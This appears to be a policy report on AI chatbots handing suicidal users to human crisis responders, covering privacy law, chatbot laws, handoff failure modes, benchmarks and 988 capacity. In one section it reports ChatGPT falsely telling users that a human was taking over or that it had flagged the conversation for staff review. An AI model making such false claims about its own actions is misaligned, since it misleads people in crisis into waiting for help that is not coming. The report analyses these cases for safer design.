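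The emergency exception lets a company tell most 911 centers what a suicidal user wrote, because cities and counties run them. It doesn't extend to most 988 centers, which are private nonprofits, even though a counselor there may be better placed to help. It doesn't cover a parent or friend either. Even a vague alert that a user discussed suicide would disclose the contents of their messages, because "contents" legally includes a message's meaning as well as its words.

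When Dana agrees to chat with a counselor and approves the note, her consent is enough. When she types that she is about to kill herself and stops replying, the company can call the 911 center in Dayton under the emergency exception. It can also message Sam, because she named Sam months ago and agreed to alerts about suicide. Otherwise, the company could not have used the emergency exception to tell Sam what she had written, even if it had Sam's number.

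It isn't settled whether the act applies to chatbots. A company could argue that the user is writing to the company itself, which would make it the intended recipient and free to consent to disclosure. The act's rule for storage and processing services also covers only providers that aren't authorized to access contents for other purposes, and many chatbot companies reserve the right to use conversations for training. A cautious company would still follow the act, and it can ask the user for consent while they are still talking.

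The public would learn little about how often companies use the emergency exception. The attorney general must give Congress a yearly count of the accounts involved, but only for disclosures to the Department of Justice, so a call to a county 911 center would not be counted.

### The FTC and state health-data laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken privacy promises. In 2023, the online counseling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had shared users' health information with Facebook and other companies for advertising, despite promising to keep it private.

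Some users say a chatbot has promised them confidentiality. If the company then sends a transcript to a crisis center without asking the user, the FTC could call the promise deceptive. A 911 call is easier to defend as fair, because the legal test for unfairness weighs the harm to consumers against the benefits. But that defense would not excuse a chatbot's promise that nobody would be told.

The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers some health apps outside HIPAA. Under this rule, sharing health information without the user's authorization can count as a breach, which the company must report to the user and the FTC. The rule might cover a chatbot that combines conversations with data from a user's medical records or watch, but it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary chatbot.

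Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect on March 31, 2024, goes further. It protects information about a person's mental health, including what a company infers from other data, so a chatbot's inference that a user is suicidal would count. The company must get consent to share such information unless sharing is necessary for something the user asked for. Consent to sharing must be separate from consent to collection, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Users can sue over violations.

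The act has exceptions for fraud and security incidents, among others, but it appears to have no general exception for saving a life. A company that calls 911 about a Washington user who has stopped replying may therefore have clear permission under federal law but not under state law. Few prosecutors would want to punish a company for calling an ambulance, and the user might not want to sue, but legislators should still add such an exception. Until they do, a company can reduce the risk by letting users turn on emergency help in advance, because sharing their information then becomes part of a service they asked for.

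### Europe's rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both clinics and chatbot companies. A company needs a legal basis to use any personal data. For health data, which would include a statement about suicidal thoughts, it must also meet one of a narrower set of conditions.

Explicit consent is one of these. It has to be specific, so the company must ask separately about the counselor and the transcript. The user can withdraw it at any time. If Dana were in Dublin and changed her mind while waiting for the counselor, the company could no longer rely on her earlier consent to send the note.

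Another condition is protecting someone's vital interests, which usually means their life. For health data, this applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A user who has lost consciousness clearly qualifies, but one who is still typing and says no may not, however worried the company is. The UK has kept much the same rule. Under guidance from its Information Commissioner's Office, a company can't use vital interests to share health data if a person capable of consenting has refused. US law is looser because the emergency exceptions in HIPAA and the Stored Communications Act don't depend on whether the person can consent. But national laws in Europe can add other grounds. UK law has one for safeguarding people at risk, which could allow some disclosures that vital interests would not.

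The GDPR also requires data minimization, which means using only data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. This requirement applies even when the user consents, and it favors a short note over a transcript.

OpenAI says it relies on its legitimate interests in protecting users and others when it handles data about trusted contacts who do not use its services. It may also rely on vital interests in exceptional cases involving a serious or imminent threat to someone's life or safety. Both grounds concern the contact's own data, such as their name, email address and phone number. Legitimate interests can be enough for handling an email address, but they aren't among the conditions for handling health data, so OpenAI must also meet one of those conditions to tell the contact that the user discussed suicide. The most obvious one is the user's consent when they set up the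 feature, if it was explicit.

The contact also has rights, and can object by declining the invitation or removing themselves later. OpenAI says it generally keeps the contact's details only as long as it needs them to run the feature. A company that copies this design should remember that the contact has not chosen to use its chatbot.

### What chatbot laws demand

The laws above mostly limit what a company may share. Chatbot laws instead require it to respond when a user seems suicidal, but the large companies already do roughly what these laws require.

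| Law | In force | Protocol | Referral | Report | Live transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 5, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| California's SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Yes, and the company must publish it | Yes | Yearly, from July 1, 2027 | No |
| Companion laws in ten other states | Hawaii by September 2026, the rest in 2027 | Yes | Yes | Some companies must publish their protocol | Apparently none, though three states require escalation procedures |
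| California's Adam's Law, for children | Main duties from July 1, 2027 | Yes | Yes | Independent audits, the first due by 2029 for large companies already operating | No, but direct access to 988 is one of two options |

New York requires companies that offer an AI companion to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer users who express them to a crisis service such as 988, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. The law applies to systems that simulate a sustained human relationship. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

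The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, and the law firm Nelson Mullins describes it as fairly close to New York's law. It prohibits companies from operating a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

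From July 2027, companies must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they issued in the previous year. The reports can't include personal information, which is a sensible protection, but they will count notices shown rather than people who reached a counselor. If a chatbot shows one user the same banner ten times, the company could report ten referrals even if the user never called. The state would learn more by also asking how many users opened the helpline and, once live handoffs exist, how many handoffs a responder acknowledged.

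SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service, so a bank's support bot may have no duty under this law to refer a customer who mentions suicide while disputing a debt. How a law defines the bots it covers may therefore matter as much as the duties it imposes. In September 2026, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* reported that technology companies were seeking wording in state bills that would exempt some of their key products.

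*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares New York's law and SB 243 with ten others. Hawaii's was already in force. Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All 12 require a protocol that detects suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers users to help. Several also cover other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence toward others.

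Colorado, Georgia and Oregon come closest to requiring a handoff. Companies' protocols in these states must include escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, the company must use clinical best practices and expertise to decide on "additional intervention" for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Depending on how strictly the state reads that phrase, it could mean a live connection to a counselor or just a longer message from the chatbot.

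California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, adds duties toward users under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies would have to alert parents if a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm. The law is more flexible than that. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a company to do at least one of two things when it determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm:

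- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, and tell the child that it is doing so
- give the child streamlined access to connect directly with 988 or an equivalent helpline

A company could probably satisfy the second option with a button that dials 988, but that would still be a cold referral. The law sets only a minimum, so a company could choose to do both.

Under the first option, the company should notify the parent only if this does not risk serious harm to the child, which is a useful safeguard against alerting an abusive parent. But the company may know very little about the family, so it should at least ask the child whether telling a parent would be safe. The final law also sets a loose deadline, requiring notice "as soon as practicable". An earlier version required notice within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk, according to a June 2026 committee analysis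 from the California Legislature. The final wording avoids implying that 12 hours is acceptable in an emergency, but it will be harder to enforce.

New York has passed a second chatbot law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. As LaCasse describes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, it bars companies from offering children chatbots with 12 kinds of unsafe features, such as encouraging self-harm or pretending to be human. The law mainly restricts what chatbots may do, rather than specifying whom they should bring in.

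More laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. A company that designs its handoffs to meet only the current legal minimum will probably have to redesign them soon.

### What can happen to the information afterward?

Once a responder receives a handoff note, the rules that bound the sender may not bind the responder. For instance, HIPAA may stop protecting a patient's information once a clinic sends it to someone the law doesn't cover, such as a friend. The best-known case of data reuse in crisis care involved a crisis line rather than an AI company.

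Crisis Text Line is a US nonprofit whose counselors talk with people by text message. In 2022, journalists revealed that it had shared anonymized data from its conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had created. Neville (2025) recounts in *When Help Isn’t Fully Human* that Loris was to use the data to build customer service software, and that Crisis Text Line would share in the profits to support its work. Crisis Text Line did not sell the data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a watchdog group, condemned the arrangement as a violation of public trust, and Crisis Text Line quickly ended it.

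The purpose was to raise money, which crisis lines need. But people had texted about some of the worst moments of their lives to get help, not to improve customer service. Neville points out that someone in crisis may be unable to read or understand terms of service, so a clause there is poor evidence that they agreed.

Privacy law might not have prevented this. HIPAA does not restrict properly de-identified data, and the GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data. But conversations are hard to anonymize because a person's story can identify them even without their name. Dana's note would still describe someone in Dayton who lost her job three weeks ago and lives with her brother. Even if nobody could identify her, she might object to a company profiting from her note. A company should therefore ask for separate permission before using handoff data for research or products, and should not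 ask during the crisis.

Responders can also reuse conversations informally. One Crisis Text Line volunteer told Neville that they pasted excerpts from real conversations into ChatGPT to get ideas for replies. Doing this with a handoff note could send the user's words to a second AI company without the user's knowledge. If responders need an AI tool, their center should provide one whose supplier has agreed not to keep the text or train on it.

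Policies also vary between crisis lines. *Crisis Line Confidentiality Policies* (2022), a compilation of US lines' public statements from August 2022, reported that 988 might monitor or record calls for training and quality. The LGBT National Hotline said it made no recordings. These policies may have changed since then. An AI system that offers a choice of responders could tell users how their policies differ, since some people will care a great deal.

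A promise never to sell conversations protects users much less if a buyer can acquire the whole company, including its records, and change the policy. When Character.AI went into bankruptcy, a bipartisan group of states filed a notice asking for consumer protections in any sale of the business, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *AG Brown seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The states were concerned about sensitive information as well as harm to children.

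Adam's Law bars a company from selling personal information it gathers from children through the chatbot. The company may use or share that information only for specific purposes, including to provide what the child asked for, protect users' safety or comply with the law. Sharing it with a counselor during a handoff fits the safety purpose, but using it to train a customer service product would not.

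The same law requires companies to keep some records longer. After a company notifies a parent about an imminent threat, or learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must preserve the relevant ones for at least three years. These records could help a family find out what happened, but a thief or a careless employee could also expose them. The company should store them separately and keep them out of training data.

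For adults, a contract between the AI company and the responder's organization can fill many of the gaps. An AI company could copy the limits on use in NENA's sample memorandum and add a date for deleting the note, a ban on using it for training or advertising, and a condition that any buyer must accept the same terms. The company should also keep a short record of what it sent, to whom, and on what ground, so that it can answer users who ask.

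### What can a company send, and on what ground?

The table shows how these rules apply to a general chatbot company in the US, assuming the Stored Communications Act covers it. The emergency column covers cases involving a danger of death or serious injury when the user has not consented. State law may be stricter, and in Europe the company would usually also have to show that the user was unable to consent.

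| Information | The user consents | Emergency without consent | No legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Send it to the responder the user agreed to | Tell a 911 center the facts that relate to the emergency, but not a friend or a private crisis line | Do not send it. Show the user a helpline and offer to write a note they can share themselves |
| Transcript | Send only the parts the user agreed to share | Give a 911 center only the messages that relate to the emergency | Do not send it, even with the name removed |
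| Identity, such as a name or phone number | Send what the user chose to give | Give it to a 911 center | Do not send it. The federal act lets a company give customer records to private parties, but naming someone as suicidal could break state law or the company's own promises |
| Location | Send a town to find a local service, or an address if the user wants a visit | Give a 911 center the most precise location available, with its source and age | Do not send it. Ask the user for a town and use it only to choose which helpline to show |

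## How do handoffs fail in customer service and between AI agents?

AI systems in customer service transfer people to live humans every day, which the large chatbots do not do in a crisis. Developers of AI agents have had to work out how one agent can take over another's unfinished job. Handoffs in both fields can fail at any step, from an AI that never offers to transfer someone to a person to two helpers who each treat the other as in charge. An experiment at Alibaba measured some of these failures. Most of the other evidence comes from complaints, lawsuits and technical proposals, which can show what goes wrong but not how often.

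### The system never escalates

*Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes bank customers stuck in "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person. One person had received a collection notice for a debt they said they did not owe. The company's chat kept telling them to log in, but they had no account. A credit card customer could not get through to pay a bill on the day it was due and expected a late fee.

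Many bank chatbots at the time followed fixed scripts or looked for keywords. A current language model would probably understand both customers, but it could transfer them to a person only if the company provided one, and a company may prefer not to. The CFPB suggests that some companies may choose automation to increase revenue, since software may be less likely than a person to waive a fee.

An AI can also keep a case because it is too confident. In the framework of *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an AI should escalate when the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost is greater than the cost of a human's time. For example, if a wrong refund costs $100 and a support agent's time costs $5, the AI should escalate whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. An AI that estimates its chance of error at 2% when it is really 10% will, in this example, keep cases it should hand over.

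The researchers found that some models overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it, and that the same model can do either depending on the subject. Switching to a new model could therefore change how many customers reach a person, even if the company keeps the same rules.

A limit on attempts is a simple safeguard because it doesn't rely on the AI to assess its own performance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of agents that monitor a patient. One agent recommends what to do and another checks the recommendation for safety, so they could go back and forth forever. After two rounds, the system stops and flags the case for human review. A bank's chatbot could do the same after two unhelpful answers.

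Customers stuck in an automated loop have limited legal rights to reach a person. No US federal law appears to give them a general right to do so, though the CFPB warns that banks must handle disputes as the law requires, whatever technology they use. In the EU, the GDPR lets people ask for human intervention when a company makes a purely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. A 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, which has applied since June 2026, lets consumers ask for a human before they sign a contract, and sometimes afterward, if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. Neither rule requires the company to tell that human what the customer has already explained.

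### It escalates too late

The best evidence on timing comes from a 17-day experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled some standard requests, while still handling other chats themselves. Another 345 workers handled every chat without the agent. For the kinds of chat the AI could handle, customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

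The AI agent handled 11,069 chats. The researchers matched each one with a similar chat that a human had handled from the start.

| How the chat reached a human | Share of the AI's chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
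| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| The supervisor stepped in before any alert | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points, but the evidence is weak | Down 0.52 |
| It never did | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear difference | Down 0.86 |

Human workers could rescue a chat when the AI reached its limits, but they did much worse when the customer was already upset. After a frustration alert, they replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages, and made less effort to ask questions or propose solutions. Their empathy was about the same as in other escalated chats. These alerts tended to come late, and Wang and colleagues think the workers tried less hard because they saw little chance of saving the conversation. Pay may also have contributed, since workers apparently earned a quality bonus on other chats but not on the kinds the AI could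 handle.

The figures in the table are less reliable than the overall fall in ratings because Alibaba did not randomly assign which customers became frustrated. A customer who got angry with the AI may have been harder to please than the matched customer, regardless of whether the AI or a person answered first. Still, supervisors who stepped in early kept up their effort and got better results, which fits the researchers' explanation.

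Crisis counselors expect people to be upset, so they may not withdraw as these workers did. But a chatbot that waits for unmistakable distress will also hand over people who have spent a long time talking to it without getting help. Offering a handoff at the first clear sign of need would give both the user and the counselor a better start.

### It escalates everything

An AI that transfers every customer only adds a step before the queue, though it does avoid keeping cases it should hand off. Even at Taobao, where the AI received only standard requests, 65% of its chats ended up with a human.

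*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed set of rules for people and AI agents working together, suggests treating a high escalation rate as information about the system. When an agent declines to act, it must choose a reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a lack of authority. If hundreds of cases have the same reason, the company may need to clarify a policy or give the agent another tool instead of hiring more staff.

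CHAP also offers a smaller step than a handoff. In one scenario, a customer with two open orders makes an ambiguous request to cancel only one. The agent sends a human a short question with a few possible answers, then finishes the job itself, so the customer doesn't have to wait in another queue or meet a new helper. A crisis chatbot could similarly ask a clinician for advice while it continues the conversation, as long as the user knows someone else may read what they write.

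Companies should be careful about using satisfaction scores to decide which chats to escalate. Taobao customers gave lower ratings to chats that the AI finished alone, but they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. They may have disliked how the AI communicated rather than needed a person to solve the problem.

### It announces a handoff that does not exist

In early July 2025, Zane Shamblin, 23, told ChatGPT that he might allow himself not to want to exist. ChatGPT replied that it was "letting a human take over from here", described that person as trained to support him, and told him to wait. When he asked whether it could do that, ChatGPT said it could not and that the message appeared automatically. He died by suicide later that month.

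Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera (2025), who reviewed the chats for CNN, report that the promise appeared again on the night he died. His parents are suing OpenAI. Their *Amended Complaint* (Lanier Law Firm, 2026) alleges that the message appeared five times that night, that only one of the five mentioned 988, and that ChatGPT did not notify anyone.

The case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in California, according to Tech Justice Law, which helps represent the family. When the parents sued, OpenAI told CNN that it was reviewing the details and had updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to better recognize distress and guide people toward real-world support. Nobody can know whether a real handoff would have saved him.

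The design failure is clear regardless of how the court rules. A false announcement can be worse than no announcement because it gives someone a reason to wait for help instead of calling for it. Once they discover it was false, they also have less reason to believe a true one.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, received similar false assurances after he realized that ChatGPT had been encouraging his delusions. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT repeatedly told Brooks it had flagged the conversation and that OpenAI's staff would review it. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, studied the conversation and found these claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT could now flag conversations for review. OpenAI confirmed that it could not. The company told Nolan that the conversation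 involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

Even a former safety researcher could not be sure whether a handoff was real, so an ordinary user has little chance of telling. Asking the chatbot is not a reliable way to find out. ChatGPT correctly told Shamblin what it could do, but it insisted to Brooks that the reports were real. Even its explanation that the message to Shamblin was automatic may have been a guess.

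The safest fix is to have separate software announce the handoff instead of the language model. That software should display "A counselor has joined" only after it receives the counselor's acknowledgment, and the company should block any claim of a handoff that the model writes itself. Until the counselor responds, an honest message would be "I'm trying to reach a counselor, but nobody has answered yet. You can call or text 988 now."

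Customer service has a less serious version of this problem. One bank customer told the CFPB that a chat agent had promised to open a dispute and give them a temporary credit within 48 hours. The following week, the customer could not find the dispute, and another agent confirmed that it had never been opened. The second agent made the same promise but could not provide a case number, and after another 48 hours there was still no dispute. A case number that the customer could look up would have exposed the failure immediately. A status line showing whether anyone has accepted the handoff could do the same for a user waiting for a counselor.

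### It sends the person to the wrong queue

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's human support staff, described the psychological harm, and included excerpts from the conversation. According to Adler, most of the replies were generic or misdirected. Support staff explained how to change ChatGPT's personalization settings but did not pass the case to the safety team.

An AI can reduce such mistakes by asking a question or two before it chooses a queue. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) tested an AI agent that does this for a company in a regulated industry. In invented scenarios, the agent classified cases up to 30.6% more accurately than the company's old system. More than 90% of its handoffs were warranted (precision), and more than 90% of the cases that needed a handoff got one (recall). A recall of just over 90% would still leave nearly one in ten customers who needed a person without one.

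In a crisis, every extra question delays help. It is usually still worth asking whether the user is in immediate danger, because the answer separates people who need an ambulance from people who need a counselor. Other questions can wait until a responder has answered. It also helps to require whoever receives a misdirected user to find the right responder, as NENA asks of 911 centers, so that the user does not have to search again.

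### The person has to start again

Customer service software can now pass on the whole conversation to a human. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three products that do this. Microsoft's Copilot Studio can send the human the conversation history and other relevant data. A company using Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce can keep the human in the same email thread as the customer.

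The paper finds nothing in these products' documentation to show that the human understood what they received. Software can easily record that a note arrived, but only the responder can show that they understood it, so a customer may have to repeat everything even though the software worked perfectly. Taobao's workers typically had about three chats open at once, and many of the doctors who received AMIE's summaries had no chance to read them.

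AI agents that write software have a similar problem. *Handoff Debt* (2026) defines handoff debt as the work that a new agent has to repeat when it takes over an interrupted task. The paper distinguishes three kinds of takeover, in which the new agent receives the code alone, a full record of what the previous agent did, or a short structured note.

The example note has two parts. One part lists facts recorded by software, such as which files the first agent changed and which test last failed. The other is the first agent's account of the problem, what it had done, what it was unsure of and what it would do next. Dana's note similarly kept the AI's guess separate from what she had typed.

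*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes a more general package for when an agent hands a job to a human. It contains the task, the progress so far, the reason for the handoff, a saved state from which the work can resume, and a suggested next step. The table applies the package to an invented refund and to a user in crisis.

| Part | A refund | A user in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Refund a kettle that arrived broken | What the user wants, in their own words, since there may be no clear task |
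| Progress | The AI found the order and checked the customer's photo | What the chatbot has already asked and offered |
| Reason | The refund is above the AI's $50 limit | The statements that led to the escalation |
| Saved state | The refund form is complete but not submitted | Only a dated record of what the user said, because their condition can change |
| Suggested next step | Approve the refund or ask for another photo | Usually nothing, because the counselor should talk to the user first |

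Software can recover from a late handoff much better than Taobao's customers did if it has a good record of the conversation. In one of its tests, *The Handoff Tax* (2026) had a cheaper AI model begin a coding task and a more expensive one finish it from the unedited history. The task's details came out gradually over the conversation, as they often do with customers. The cheaper model scored 85 alone, and the more expensive one scored 95. With a late handoff, the pair scored 94 at less than half the cost of using the more expensive model throughout.

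In the study's database tasks, however, the more expensive model scored lower than the cheaper one, so escalating to a supposedly better model does not always improve the result. The tests also left out what went wrong at Taobao, because they involved no customers who could become frustrated while waiting and no human responders who could give up on them.

### Nobody acknowledges the handoff

A message can reach the right person without anyone acting on it. In a 2026 lawsuit, a woman identified as Jane Doe says she reported a male ChatGPT user who was stalking her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the suit alleges that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow up or restrict his account. If this is accurate, OpenAI confirmed that someone had read her report without telling her whether anyone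 had taken responsibility for it.

CHAP makes that distinction part of the process. At the end of a shift, a worker proposes a handoff that lists each task's current status, the next action, anything blocking it, and any rules that apply. The tasks belong to the first worker until the next worker accepts them, and then the software reassigns them.

A crisis service could use the same rule and give a counselor a minute or two to respond before the system tries another and tells the user it is still looking. The counselor's button should mean "I am talking to this person now", because "received" could mean only that the note is on their screen.

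### Each side thinks the other is in charge

When the AI stops responding before the human starts, the failure is hard to document because from the outside it looks like a handoff that nobody accepted. Suppose Dana's chatbot goes quiet as soon as a counselor opens the note about her, but the counselor is still finishing another chat. The counselor thinks the chatbot is keeping Dana company. Dana gets no reply, while the company's records show that she is with a counselor.

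*XFlow* (2026), a system for programming groups of AI agents, tries to prevent this by making responsibility explicit. It treats deciding which step comes next as separate from deciding who should do it, so each handoff names the new owner and the condition that must be met first. A handoff can also give a reason. In the paper's example, a brief goes to a publisher once it has passed review.

But that condition can be met without the publisher noticing the brief. For a person in crisis, the condition should be that the counselor has sent a first message. The chatbot would remain responsible until that message appears and then stop replying, so Dana does not get two sets of advice.

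Alibaba instead assigned a worker to every AI chat from the beginning, and that worker was responsible for the outcome even while the AI was replying. This removes most of the doubt about who is in charge. Assigning a human to every conversation would be impossible for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but it could be practical for the much smaller number of conversations in which the system has already detected danger.

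### Why tests miss many of these failures

Developers often compare customer service agents using τ-bench or one of its successors. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an AI model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an item or change a flight. The agent has to help while following the company's policy. It passes only if the company's database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's replies contain any information the customer needed.

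This is a sensible way to score refunds but a poor way to score transfers. An agent that transfers a customer it should have helped will usually fail because the order has not changed. But if the order should stay unchanged, an agent that transfers the customer can get the same score as one that refuses the request. The database also doesn't record whether a human answered the transfer.

Yao and colleagues also measured consistency by repeating tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% on all eight attempts. Those scores are out of date, but the measure is still useful. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeded 90% of the time would succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time. A company should also test its handoffs repeatedly, because one successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability.

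The benchmark still has problems. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts it for Japanese, reports that some tasks are impossible to solve and that the way the benchmark combines scores makes some models look better than they are. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that customers played by AI are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

Some newer tests mark correct transfers as failures. *MM-tau-p$^2$* (2026) describes customers whose phones had a locked SIM card, which the agent could not fix. The agent correctly identified the problem and transferred them to a human, but the AI judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, sometimes scored this as a failure. They also gave contradictory scores to similar conversations. These errors affect hard tasks most, because hard tasks are the most likely to require a transfer. A developer who used these scores to choose an agent could pick one that keeps cases it should hand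 over.

*SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, has a better rule. The agent's final reply must connect the customer with a human if the customer needed one, and must not do so otherwise. Giving a phone number, email address or general support page does not count as connecting them, so the helplines that ChatGPT and Claude display would not count as escalation.

But the rule accepts a reply that only tells the customer a human will contact them. It checks only the text of the reply, so the false promises to Shamblin and Brooks would also earn credit. A test of a real service should also check for the responder's acknowledgment.

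Even a test that includes a transfer may end before the handoff is complete. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that talk on the phone, requires the simulated caller to leave as soon as the transfer begins, without speaking to the human. The benchmark can therefore show whether an agent starts a transfer when it should, but not whether anyone picks up, knows why the person is calling or takes over. To test those steps, a company would need people to pose as users and stay on the line until a responder has helped them.

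### Which lessons apply to a person in crisis?

The rules about honesty and responsibility apply to a crisis with little change, but other practices depend on features of customer service that a crisis lacks.

A company can usually fix a mishandled refund by returning the money, waiving the late fee and apologizing, so it can reasonably decide when to escalate by comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of a support agent's time. This approach doesn't work when a mistake could lead to a death. If the company treats a death as vastly worse than an unnecessary escalation, even a tiny chance of death justifies escalating, and the system will escalate almost everyone who mentions suicide. This would overwhelm the responders, and police visits would harm some users. Clinicians therefore need to help set the threshold for escalation, and the system needs options between doing nothing and sending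 someone to the user's door.

A support agent can also resume from saved state. The order for the broken kettle will be the same in the morning, so the agent can continue from the last completed step. But a suicidal person may start drinking, find a friend to talk to or change their mind within ten minutes, so the counselor has to ask about their safety again.

When CHAP's agent asks a human a question and gets no answer in time, it goes ahead with a default choice. This is fine for an ambiguous order, but in a crisis the system must not treat silence from a counselor or the user as a sign that everything is all right.

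The usual measures of success can also mislead. Taobao treats a customer's return within a week as a sign that the first chat may not have solved the problem. But a suicidal person who contacts a counselor again may be doing what their safety plan recommends, and a service that tried to reduce repeat contacts could discourage them from doing so.

The CFPB learned about bank chatbots' failures from customer complaints, but someone failed by a crisis handoff may be too ill or discouraged to complain, or may have died. An AI company therefore can't rely on complaints to find these failures and has to follow up on every handoff it starts, including those that nobody accepted.

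## Are there enough responders, and how many alerts would be false?

US crisis lines could not talk to everyone a large chatbot might flag, and even an accurate detector would mostly flag people who are not at risk. A company can still offer warm handoffs if it reserves responders for people who want or clearly need them, and checks that a responder is free before promising a handoff.

### How many people might need a responder?

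OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best public estimate, which is that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If the share has not changed, that is about 1.8 million people a week worldwide.

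OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the estimate could change materially. Small errors matter a lot when an event is this rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly counted one user in 2,000, a third of the 0.15% would be mistakes. The estimate also leaves out people who only hint at suicide and includes people who are in no immediate danger.

KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that the 988 Lifeline, which serves only the US, received more than 600,000 calls, texts and chats a month over the past year, and often around 700,000 since late 2025. The higher figure is about 160,000 a week. OpenAI did not break down its worldwide estimate of 1.8 million people by country, so the two figures can't be compared directly. But if a tenth of those people were in the US, they would outnumber 988's weekly contacts.

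Some of those people already contact 988, and many would refuse a handoff. But Wise (2026) reports in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988, so an easier route could bring in many who don't contact it now.

### How much can 988 handle?

GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026) reports that 988 centers received about 7.4 million contacts in the year to September 2025, 23% more than the year before.

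| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contacts | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| Share answered, by month | 89–90% | 95–99% | 77–95% |
| Average wait, by month | About 30 seconds | 1 to 9 minutes | 1 to 5 minutes |

A handoff from a chatbot would most naturally arrive as a chat, the kind of contact 988 has most often failed to answer. Chats also take longer than calls. At Centerstone, a large 988 provider, chats and texts typically last 45 minutes and calls 15, according to *988 calls are rising* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

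Local capacity varies widely. GAO found that in states with local chat services in September 2025, local centers answered between 6% and 95% of the chats they received. The network sends a chat to a national backup center if no local counselor answers within about five minutes. LAist's *With demand up and funding down, California suicide and crisis centers struggle* reports that California's centers rerouted 65% of chats and texts to other states last year because they had too few counselors.

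Most 988 centers are already short of staff. Matthews, Holliday and colleagues surveyed the leaders of 159 of the network's 206 centers in 2025 (*Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*, 2026). Of those who answered the staffing question, 71% said their center was understaffed, and 89% of all respondents had difficulty getting the resources to hire. Centerstone's new staff complete 120 hours of onboarding, so a center could not quickly add counselors when a chatbot launched a handoff feature.

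Funding is uncertain too. The federal government is paying Vibrant $255 million over five years to run the network, according to Open Minds' *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million To Vibrant Emotional Health*, but KFF notes that states are largely responsible for funding the centers. Only 12 states have passed a phone fee to support 988. Code (2026) reports in *Wisconsin’s 988 Crisis Lifeline a Success But Faces Funding Shortage* that Wisconsin's legislature has not provided permanent funding. Officials in one state told GAO that without federal money they would have to phase out texts and chats, the services a chatbot handoff would probably rely on.

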